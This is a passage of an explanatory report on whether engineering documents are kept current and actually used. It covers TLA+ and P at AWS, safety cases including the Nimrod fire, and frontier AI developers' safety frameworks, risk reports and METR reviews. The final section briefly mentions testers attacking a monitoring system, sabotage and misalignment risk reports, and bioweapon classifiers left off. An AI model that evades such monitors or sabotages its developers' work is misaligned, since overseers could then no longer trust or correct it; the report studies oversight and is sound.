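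Chris Newcombe had tried to interest colleagues in TLA+ before the DynamoDB work, but they had little time for it without a pressing need. Afterwards, the engineers promoted it in a presentation called "Debugging Designs". They described it as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", because many colleagues thought formal methods were impractical. A team working on S3 immediately asked for help. It had been considering writing its own program to try every possible execution of a new algorithm, so TLA+ saved it some work. Managers later began setting aside time for TLA+ in their annual plans.

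These engineers wrote specifications mostly to fix their own designs, so they got much of the benefit themselves, unlike the development teams at the financial firm that Woods and Bashroush describe. Specifications also helped AWS engineers make systems faster. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025), report that engineers modelling a database protocol found a way to cut the network round trips needed to commit a transaction from two to one and a half.

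### Models that engineers left behind

Engineers who heard about TLA+ usually asked how they could know that the code implemented the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we do not know".

They also wrote that a specification remains useful over a system's lifetime. Rath, for example, reused the DynamoDB specification when designing a way to move data between data centres, and TLC found a bug in the first design. But such reuse was probably not typical. In *TLA+ at AWS*, Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) reported that a search of the company's code found more than 100 TLA+ models, but described the use of TLA+ as "sporadic" and ad hoc. In their account, an engineer with a hard problem learns TLA+, writes a model, corrects the protocol and "moves on". They said TLA+ was weak at, among other things, avoiding drift and checking conformance.

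Such a model was written only once, but it counts as used because it changed a decision. The engineer wanted to find an error in a design, and the model had served its purpose once that was done. Relying on it two years later as a description of the running system would be a mistake. The slides do not report how many of the 100 models were kept up to date.

AWS staff also revised their view of how easy TLA+ is to learn. According to the 2015 article, engineers from entry level up got useful results in two to three weeks, sometimes by studying in their own time. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche also described quick learning but added "survival bias?" in brackets. Brooker and Desai wrote that as use spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to become productive. Marc Brooker co-wrote the 2015 article, which makes this admission more convincing. The early figure probably described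 people who were unusually keen or desperate.

Since 2019 AWS has developed another language, P, in which engineers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages, which is roughly how Amazon's developers already thought about their services. The S3 team used P to check the design for a stronger guarantee that a customer who writes data and then reads it back always gets the new version.

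### Keeping specifications linked to code

P was easier to learn, but a P specification could still drift from the code. According to the P documentation, AWS service teams repeatedly pointed out that they ship the implementation, not the design. In 2023 the P team built PObserve, which checks logs from tests or production against the specification. If the storage service in the earlier example logged `Send`, `Delete`, `Save`, the log would fail the check against the corrected specification because the deletion came too early.

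Researchers have built similar checks for TLA+. In *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024), the model checker TLC can fill in details missing from the log, and engineers can easily repeat the check after changing the specification or the code. The main limitation is that a log covers only what the system did, so a dangerous sequence that has not happened yet won't appear in it. The logging code can also be wrong, and *OmniLink* (2026), another method for TLA+, is designed not to rely on that code being correct.

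When the specification and the code disagree, somebody has to decide which to change. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) found several mismatches, including wrong message types and incorrect conditions, and revised the specification to match the code. That makes sense when the purpose is to search an accurate model of the system for bugs, but it would defeat the purpose of a specification that sets limits on what the system may do.

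AWS tied specification to code much more closely in ShardStore, a program that stores S3 data on disks. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes a "reference model" for each component, a very simple program that behaves as the component should. For a complicated index stored on disk, the model is an ordinary lookup table in memory. A test sends the same random series of operations to the component and the model, then compares the results. The models total 450 lines, compared with 44,048 for the implementation.

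Bornholt and colleagues first wrote models in specialist languages, including Alloy and the language of SPIN. They rewrote the models in Rust, the language of the product, after discussing long-term maintenance with the ShardStore team. Engineers also use the models in place of real components in other tests, so anyone who changes a component has to update its model to avoid breaking the build. After seeing the first results, engineers asked for the checks to block releases. Like the Koala descriptions at Philips, the models are therefore kept current and can change a decision, but they also cover some of the software's behaviour.

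The checks stopped 16 problems from reaching production. Two were mistakes in the reference models, so the comparison tested the specification as well as the code.

The formal-methods work on ShardStore took two experts nine months full-time and a third expert three months. The models and checks together are about a fifth the size of the implementation. ShardStore's own engineers, who had no previous experience with formal methods, then took over most of the work, although they had last edited only 18% of the lines in the test code. The method gives weaker guarantees than a proof. It missed one bug because every test used a cache so large that the faulty code hardly ever ran. A reviewer found the bug by reading the code.

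Brooker and Desai describe other lightweight methods at AWS, such as feeding a program large amounts of random input and running a distributed system in a simulator that controls the timing of every message. These methods brought formal methods closer to the engineering teams, and a formal specification can supply the right answers for such tests. AWS saves full proofs for critical boundaries. For Cedar, a language for writing access permissions, a team proved security properties of one version and tests the production version against it. AWS published the code and test procedures so that customers can check the work. This makes the third level of use possible, but doesn't show that any customer has done the checking.

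### What is unusual about Amazon

AWS can afford to employ specialists and develop its own specification language. It also has an unusually strong reason to look for rare bugs. S3 already regularly handled 1.1 million requests per second when Newcombe and colleagues wrote, so a fault affecting one request in a billion would have occurred about every 15 minutes. Most companies have less to gain from finding such a fault and would find it harder to pay for the experts.

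Amazon's problems also suit formal specification because engineers can agree on requirements, such as that a storage service must never lose data it has accepted, and write them in a line or two. Some important failures at AWS are harder to capture this way. For example, a brief slowdown can make customers' programs retry their requests, and the extra load can keep the service unusable long after the slowdown's cause has gone. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to predict this from a specification. Brooker and Desai count such failures among the most important causes of cloud outages, and AWS increasingly uses simulation to study them.

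The published accounts come from people who introduced these methods at AWS or built the tools. None compares similar teams with and without formal specifications, or counts the teams that tried TLA+ and gave up. Little has been published about other companies either. *Industrial Use of TLA+*, a page on Lamport's website, confirms that Intel was still using the language in 2014 but has no information about Intel after that.

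### Surveys of formal methods users

Surveys cover many more organisations, but most of the respondents already favour formal methods. For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol invited 170 prominent experts, and 130 took part. Each could choose up to 12 factors that limit adoption in industry. These were some of the results:

| Limiting factor | Share of experts |
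|---|---|
| Engineers lack training in formal methods | 71.5% |
| Academic tools are limited and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods fit poorly into the industrial design life cycle | 66.9% |
| Formal methods are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| They cost too much, with no perceived immediate value | 26.9% |
| They focus on the wrong problems | 7.7% |

Weak tools and poor integration into the life cycle are also common reasons for not adopting ADLs, so they are not specific to architecture languages. The experts were more likely to blame engineers' training than the methods themselves, as one might expect from people who develop and teach those methods. But 66.9% also agreed that academic researchers put too little effort into usable, robust tools. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) still cites the top four factors, and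 describes a US defence research programme that aims to make the tools usable without intensive training.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed a broader group online between August 2017 and March 2019. They reached people largely through specialist channels and received 216 responses, an estimated response rate of 1–2%. Of the respondents, 180 had applied formal methods in at least one field. They generally found the methods useful but hard to use. They rated scaling to large systems as the toughest obstacle, followed by skills and education. Respondents who planned to use formal methods less gave weak tools as their main obstacle, which gives some support to the tooling account.

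Respondents considered maintainability the least difficult of the listed obstacles, which seems to conflict with the evidence on drift. It also differs from the findings of *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 practitioners about deductive verification, in which engineers prove that code satisfies its specification, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Twelve of the 29 practitioners said proofs were hard to maintain as software changes, and eight complained that proofs were unstable, so that a slight change to a definition could break apparently unrelated proofs.

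The two studies may both be right. In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, 72% of respondents had used formal methods in an academic setting and 50% in practice. A researcher can often finish a case study without maintaining it for years. Difficulty also depends on the method. Respondents who used theorem proving were more likely than those who used model checking to rate maintainability as tough, since engineers can rerun a model checker such as TLC after a change but may have to repair a proof by hand.

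Garavel and colleagues found that 97% of the experts they surveyed thought formal methods would definitely or probably make long-term maintenance easier. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), which argues for formal verification, admits that the evidence for this benefit is still largely anecdotal.

Cost remains a common objection. Ten of Brugger and colleagues' 29 interviewees cited the balance of costs and benefits as a barrier, and 19 said the work requires a lot of expertise. Even this was a sympathetic group, since 17 of the original 30 had helped develop tools they used. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) argues that language models have changed the cost of writing and maintaining specifications.

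Lower costs would not help much if people can't say exactly what they want. Eleven of the 29 interviewees thought verification was infeasible or of limited use without well-defined requirements. One said the bottleneck was getting the user's intention into writing at all, even in ordinary language.

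## Safety cases in aviation, defence and other regulated industries

Companies could mostly choose whether to use an ADL or TLA+. In some dangerous industries, a regulator or customer requires a safety case, so somebody has to write down why a system is safe whether or not this helps their own work. These industries are therefore a good place to see what compulsion can achieve.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

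Like the one-sentence example for the office assistant, a full safety case consists of a claim, some evidence and an argument connecting them. The argument usually depends on unproved assumptions. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* compares a safety case to a trial, in which evidence won't convince a jury unless a lawyer explains how it bears on the verdict.

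Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes it as the most widely used notation. GSN calls a claim a "goal", a step in the argument a "strategy" and an item of evidence a "solution". Here is an invented example for an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. In a real GSN diagram, each line would be a labelled shape, and arrows would replace the indentation.

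```
G1  Goal: the pump is acceptably safe to use
    C1  Context: adult patients on a hospital ward
    S1  Strategy: deal with each identified hazard in turn
        A1  Assumption: there are no other serious hazards
        G2  Goal: the pump never delivers more than the set dose
            Sn1  Solution: report on 500 flow tests
        G3  Goal: a nurse learns within 10 seconds if the flow stops
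            Sn2  Solution: report on alarm trials
```

A reviewer can start from any piece of evidence and trace what depends on it. If the alarm trials took place in a quiet laboratory, they are weak evidence about a noisy ward, so G3 lacks support and G1 does too. If the hospital wants to use the pump for children, C1 no longer holds and somebody has to reconsider the whole argument. GSN has rules about which shapes may connect to which, but the text inside them is ordinary English, and checking the rules would not reveal that the laboratory was too quiet.

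The weakest point is A1. Engineers can search carefully for hazards, but they can't be certain they have found them all. Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, notes that most safety arguments contain a step like this, and that an accident from an unidentified hazard would refute the conclusion. Stating the assumption as a premise makes the rest of the argument valid, but the premise remains uncertain.

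### Where regulators require safety cases

Until 1974, British safety law consisted largely of detailed rules for particular industries, which regulators wrote after accidents and could not keep up to date with technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act set general goals instead. Safety cases became a common way to show that a company had met those goals, though the Act did not require them. The nuclear industry already had to produce them under a 1965 licensing law. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry led to a legal requirement in 1992 for offshore installations to have safety cases. Regulations extended the requirement to British military aircraft in September 2002.

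US regulators have used safety cases more selectively. Denney's *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* lists their use for infusion pumps, nuclear waste disposal and the approval of unmanned aircraft operations.

Commercial aircraft software has a good record with a checklist rather than safety cases. *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) reports that the DO-178C guidelines list 71 objectives for the most critical software, and that there had been no incidents due to flaws in how programmers implemented the software. Such a checklist works best when engineers already know what tends to go wrong. Safety cases are supposed to cope better with novelty, but *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that even they have traditionally relied on stable designs and known failure modes, which modern AI lacks.

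The legal duty did produce documents. The UK Ministry of Defence gives several reasons for wanting them. One is that high staff turnover makes it easy for a large organisation to forget why it made a decision. Another is that written justifications carry more weight in law than spoken testimony, a benefit that doesn't require anyone to read the document before an accident.

Lord Cullen found much the same problem on the railways when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Operators relied too much on consultants to write their safety cases, which were produced mainly to comply with regulations. A former railway inspector said that auditors tended to check paperwork instead of what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Yet some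 executives who had involved their employees were surprised by how valuable the employees' contributions were.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after air-to-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had come into contact with a hot-air duct at the bottom of the fuselage, in an area the crew could not reach. The danger had built up over two decades of design changes. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and made air-to-air refuelling permanent in about 1989.

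The Nimrod's safety case was supposed to find such hazards before they killed anyone. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases between 2001 and 2004. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The finished document, from 2005, contained some remarkable errors:

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
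|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and suppress a fire in the area | The area had no such equipment |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the duct had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

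Somebody who maintained or flew Nimrods could have corrected most of this table in a few minutes. But the staff at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, did not help write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. People could get full access to it only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct. Its staff gave the impression at the handover meetings that they had finished the job. The ministry's team then classified H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports.

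The inquiry blamed box-ticking because nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. That assumption made writing the argument clerical work, and each organisation could finish its part without finding out whether the aircraft was safe. The manufacturer could deliver its reports, the ministry's team could deal with the remaining entries on the list, and the adviser could sign. This did not change even after a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished. The inquiry thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

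The Nimrod arrangements included an independent adviser, so on paper they look like the third of the four levels of use. In practice, the safety case never got past the first level. An outside check requires somebody to compare the document with the aircraft, and appointing a company to do this does not ensure that it happens.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. This is more credible than most counterfactual claims because the errors were easy to check and the hazard was already on the list. He wanted to keep safety cases, and still called them "invaluable" in his 2017 speech. He recommended bringing the work in-house, making the documents much shorter, and giving the people who fly and maintain aircraft a major role in writing them. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that writers would start by looking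 for danger instead of defending a conclusion.

The Military Aviation Authority now regulates these safety cases separately from the people who run the aircraft. Its manual makes the operator responsible for the safety case once an aircraft is in service. But even after a famous disaster and the creation of a new regulator, the manual reports that safety cases are still too often just collections of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

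### Do safety cases work?

Unmanned aircraft provide a more encouraging example. Pilots are normally expected to see and avoid other traffic, which is impossible if nobody is on board. For MIZOPEX, a 2013 mission to study Arctic sea ice, NASA proposed to detect other aircraft with a radar on the ground and wrote a safety case, and the US Federal Aviation Administration approved it. NASA (2017) cited MIZOPEX as a practical motivation for its research on safety cases, and argued that they are attractive for new technologies without established performance standards.

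The MIZOPEX safety case reached the fourth level of use because the flights could not go ahead unless a regulator accepted its argument. NASA had to persuade that regulator and could not rely on 30 years of successful flights instead. Reaching that level doesn't prove that the flights were safer than they would have been under another kind of review.

NASA paid for two reviews that give a broader picture of safety cases than one success and one failure can. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015), in *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, described twelve uses in a range of industries. ("Assurance case" is the general term, which also covers properties such as security.) In 2017 the same researchers used case studies and interviews with experts to assess seven claims that supporters make for assurance cases. Winstead (2025), in *When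 Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security*, summarises their verdicts, which were mostly favourable. They found it easy to substantiate the claim that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, and thought the claim that they allocate responsibility better seemed well supported. They were less sure that assurance cases make certification more efficient, though they thought it might be true once an organisation has experience with them. They also accepted that assurance cases organise information better, but warned that their rigour often makes the information less accessible.

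The seven claims do not include a claim that safety cases reduce accidents. The most general claim, that safety cases "are successful where suitable", is hard to refute because anyone can describe a failure as an unsuitable use.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, considered the 2017 review valuable but noted that it relied entirely on published literature and interviewees' accounts of their own work. The literature contained very little systematic testing. They described reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes" and judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor overall. They work at York, where GSN was developed, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of the evidence.

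They also explained why better evidence is scarce. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and few would pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers could compare the results. Safety cases should be compared with other ways of spending the same money on safety, but those have not been properly tested either. Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, despite aviation's good record.

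### Graydon's review of formal arguments

If safety cases contain bad reasoning, perhaps a program should check it. Graydon searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety arguments or similar ones, and selected 20 papers. The proposals used "formal" in very different senses. Some would only define exact rules for connecting the shapes in a diagram. Others would replace sentences with symbols, so that "the thrust reversers are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground" might become ¬*on_ground* ⇒ ¬*reversers_enabled*. Eleven of the 20 papers suggested putting some or all of the argument into a deductive logic, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion.

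The proposed benefits of formalisation included less work, fewer mistakes in filling in standard argument templates, and the ability to search a large safety case for, for example, every catastrophic hazard. Six papers claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion. Graydon found no substantial evidence in any of them that this was true, or even that there was a problem formalisation could solve.

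The best available data came from a study by William Greenwell and colleagues, who examined three safety arguments and found 45 fallacies of seven types. In 16 cases, the writer gave reasons that weren't appropriate to the claim, and in ten the language was ambiguous. Other errors included leaving out key evidence and generalising too hastily. None of the seven types was strictly a formal fallacy, meaning an error that can be recognised from the argument's structure alone, so a program that checks structure would not reliably have found them.

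Graydon illustrates the limitation with a fictional company called Desert Bank. Given the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a logic program concludes that Desert Bank is next to a river. The deduction is valid, and only someone who knows what the words mean will notice the mistake.

Formal logic also makes an argument harder to read for managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors, who may never have studied it but are among the people the safety case is meant to inform. Some of one research group's industrial partners saw no use for the formal part of its method and wanted to go straight to the informal part. The researchers replied that the formal part supplied the assumptions to be tested, but according to Graydon, they didn't explain why it had to be formal.

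A single researcher selected and classified the papers in Graydon's review, and three safety arguments are a very small sample, so the review did not show that formalisation fails. It concluded that nobody knew whether the benefits exceeded the costs, and it proposed experiments to find out. In one, volunteers would review the same argument with and without a checker, while researchers measured the time they took and the errors they missed.

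### The case for formal arguments

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed formalising only the parts of a safety argument that suit logic. A program would check those parts, leaving experts more time to judge the rest. Graydon credits Rushby as the only surveyed author to acknowledge candidly that the benefits were a hypothesis that needed testing.

Human reviewers are not very reliable, which supports Rushby's position. Each of Greenwell's reviewers missed fallacies that another had flagged. Rushby had also seen theorem provers find subtle flaws in his own proofs, so he had some reason to suspect that similar flaws might go unnoticed in safety cases.

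Formalising the pump argument would force the writer to state assumption A1, which a reviewer could then challenge. Without A1, the program could not prove from G2 and G3 that the pump is safe, because some other hazard might exist. Rushby also suggested that reviewers could remove a premise and check whether the proof still worked, to see how much depended on it.

These checks would have had mixed results on the Nimrod. A program that required every hazard to be closed would have rejected the argument while H73 was still open, which the human reviewers did not do. It would have accepted the argument once the ministry's team marked H73 as "Tolerable". It would also have accepted the premise that the area had fire-suppression equipment. Removing that premise might have shown a reviewer how much the argument depended on the equipment, but someone would still have had to check whether the equipment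 was there.

Graydon argues that people can't safely review only the informal parts either, because a premise may look fine until they see how the argument uses it. For instance, an engineer may have measured a task's running time without interruptions, while the argument applies that figure to a computer that interrupts the task constantly.

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, another safety-case researcher, later developed a framework called Assurance 2.0, which addresses some of these objections. Under it, developers start the safety case early enough for it to influence the design. They assess the argument's logical soundness separately from the strength of the evidence for its premises. To counter the habit of assuming that a system is safe, they also look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, such as a ward too noisy for the nurse to hear the pump's alarm.

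The framework also allows engineers to attach probabilities to a sound argument. Suppose they are 95% confident in each of G2 and G3 and 90% confident in A1. The chances of error are 5%, 5% and 10%, so the chance that at least one premise is false is no more than 20%, and they should be at least 80% confident that the pump is safe. The 90% is hard to justify, because A1 concerns hazards that nobody has thought of. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, found that practitioners distrusted quantitative methods and relied on peer review, checklists and searching for defeaters. Searching for defeaters is also part of Assurance 2.0, and it needs no formal logic.

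Assurance 2.0 is a more careful proposal than most of those Graydon surveyed, but it doesn't supply the missing experiments. Hawkins also wants to reduce confirmation bias and paperwork exercises, but expects the biggest gains to come from a better process for writing safety cases rather than from new notations and tools.

Safety cases also have a machine-readable standard, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), from the Object Management Group, which maintains UML. It defines a common way to store claims, arguments and evidence as data so that different tools can exchange them, much as ACME was meant to do for ADLs. Like GSN, it allows claims in ordinary language, so a file can follow the standard and still contain a bad argument.

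There is little evidence that industry uses SACM. Habli and his co-authors list this kind of modelling among the main themes of safety-case research, but warn of a gap between the tools researchers keep producing and what practitioners do. They found very little reported reuse of standard argument patterns, particularly between organisations, partly because so few people publish their experiences. Companies may likewise be using SACM without reporting it, but there is not yet good reason to think it has succeeded where ADLs failed.

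### Writing a safety case and relying on it

The legal duty got safety cases written, whereas many architecture descriptions failed because nobody wanted to write them. The duty was much less effective at getting people to use the safety cases. BAE Systems was paid for the Nimrod safety case, and none of the three organisations needed it to be accurate for their daily work. The firm that Woods and Bashroush studied had no such duty, but its production group kept the architecture description up to date because they used it.

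A regulator can count safety cases to check whether a duty to write them is being met, but it needs other evidence to tell whether anyone relies on them. It could ask mechanics when they last consulted a safety case, compare the document's revisions with changes to the aircraft, and look for a redesign or flight restriction that followed from a gap in the argument. A count in 2005 would have included the Nimrod fleet's safety case, even though hardly anyone at the fleet's home base knew it existed.

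## What frontier AI developers write about safety and whether they keep it current

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, publish a lot about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. But the Nimrod safety case was long too, and hardly anyone used it. Length matters less than whether developers revise these documents, let outsiders check them, and ever change a decision because of them.

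### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. For example, a developer might promise to add filters before releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve developers later published such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

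The best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026):

| Developer | First version | Latest version | Versions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2, April 2025 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 | 4 |

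Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep their safety frameworks current, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing its changes. OpenAI has gone much longer without revising its framework, but was still applying it to new models in August 2026.

Frequent revision is less reassuring for a safety framework than for an architecture description. Engineers should update an architecture description whenever the system changes, because it is meant to match the system. A safety framework is meant to limit what the company does, and the company can comply again by relaxing a limit it finds inconvenient.

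GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, the main change was that Anthropic no longer promised to withhold a potentially unsafe model if another developer had already released one. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge of deception, but it also means the promise was weakest under strong competition, when keeping it would have been hardest.

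OpenAI's second version was also weaker in some ways. It stopped tracking persuasion as a risk because, OpenAI argued, persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new structure was clearer but complained that OpenAI did not state how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked. Without that, it's hard to show that OpenAI has broken the policy.

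A risk similar to persuasion has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers. OpenAI published this separate framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with Californian and European rules.

Google DeepMind seems to have strengthened its safety framework in the latest revision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed a higher security standard that covers insider threats. The analysis also called the new governance section thin and noted that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

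xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published less. It released a draft framework in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months, but published one only in August. In July it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on safety tests, which also followed in August.

### Frameworks that affected a release

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than earlier models because, under its framework, it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The protections included classifiers, programs that block dangerous exchanges. The framework therefore changed a release, which is the fourth level of use.

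The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that its disclosure worsened an earlier risk rating.

The gap resembles the one in the Nimrod safety case, which described fire-suppression equipment that did not exist, although Anthropic found its mistake and published it. But a framework can change a decision on release day and still do little to ensure that the safeguard is working everywhere six months later.

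OpenAI's Preparedness Framework led to a quick public warning. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. The framework requires safeguards for a critical capability during development as well as before release, but OpenAI still decides for itself whether they are good enough.

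### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a report on one model's capabilities and safety tests, and developers normally publish it when they release the model. Developers write most cards once and then only correct them. For example, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and six days later changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one section.

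This matters less than it would for an architecture description because the trained model stays the same after release, although the software and safeguards around it may change. Each new model also gets a new card, so the series can be current even if no single card is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic estimated the speed-up in its AI progress at 1.5 times or more in its card for Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model.

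Model cards are less useful when they are published late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing this first release as experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later, when people were already using the model.

A risk report covers a developer's models together and makes a case for how likely they are to contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for obligations that Anthropic expected to take on later. Anthropic made risk reports part of its policy in version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and published full reports that February and August.

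Outsiders have found faults in these reports. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. The sample was small, the answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

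Anthropic has also corrected overstatements soon after publication. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gave the impression that testers had attacked the company's whole monitoring system. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that the testers had attacked only one key component, which matters to readers deciding how far to trust the monitoring.

### METR's review of the August risk report

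The most revealing outside check concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's framework sets a threshold for this speedup, which can be reached if the pace of progress doubles. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' worth of progress, at the baseline rate, in one year.

In the public version of the August report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a true figure above two was plausible.

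METR had access to the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, a year's work would produce about 11 days less than two years of progress at the old pace. "Less than two" was literally true, but many readers would have imagined a larger gap. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

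METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a second study published the same day, reports that most of the team judged Anthropic was by then improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but reasonable changes to one assumption about task difficulty produced anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A program could easily check whether the factor is above two, but only after experts had argued about what the factor was.

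METR's check was much better than the one on the Nimrod, whose independent adviser signed without reading the manufacturer's reports. METR examined internal data, interviewed staff and disagreed in public. The public still can't repeat the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for the second study, saying the material could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

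METR has also done lighter reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. A review based only on the report can find a weak argument, but it would probably miss a false premise about Anthropic's systems.

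### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the successive versions:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
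| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because its condition covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Allowing for expectations is sensible, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But outsiders find a forecast harder to check than a measurement, and METR's published assessment left out forecasts for future models because of the redactions.

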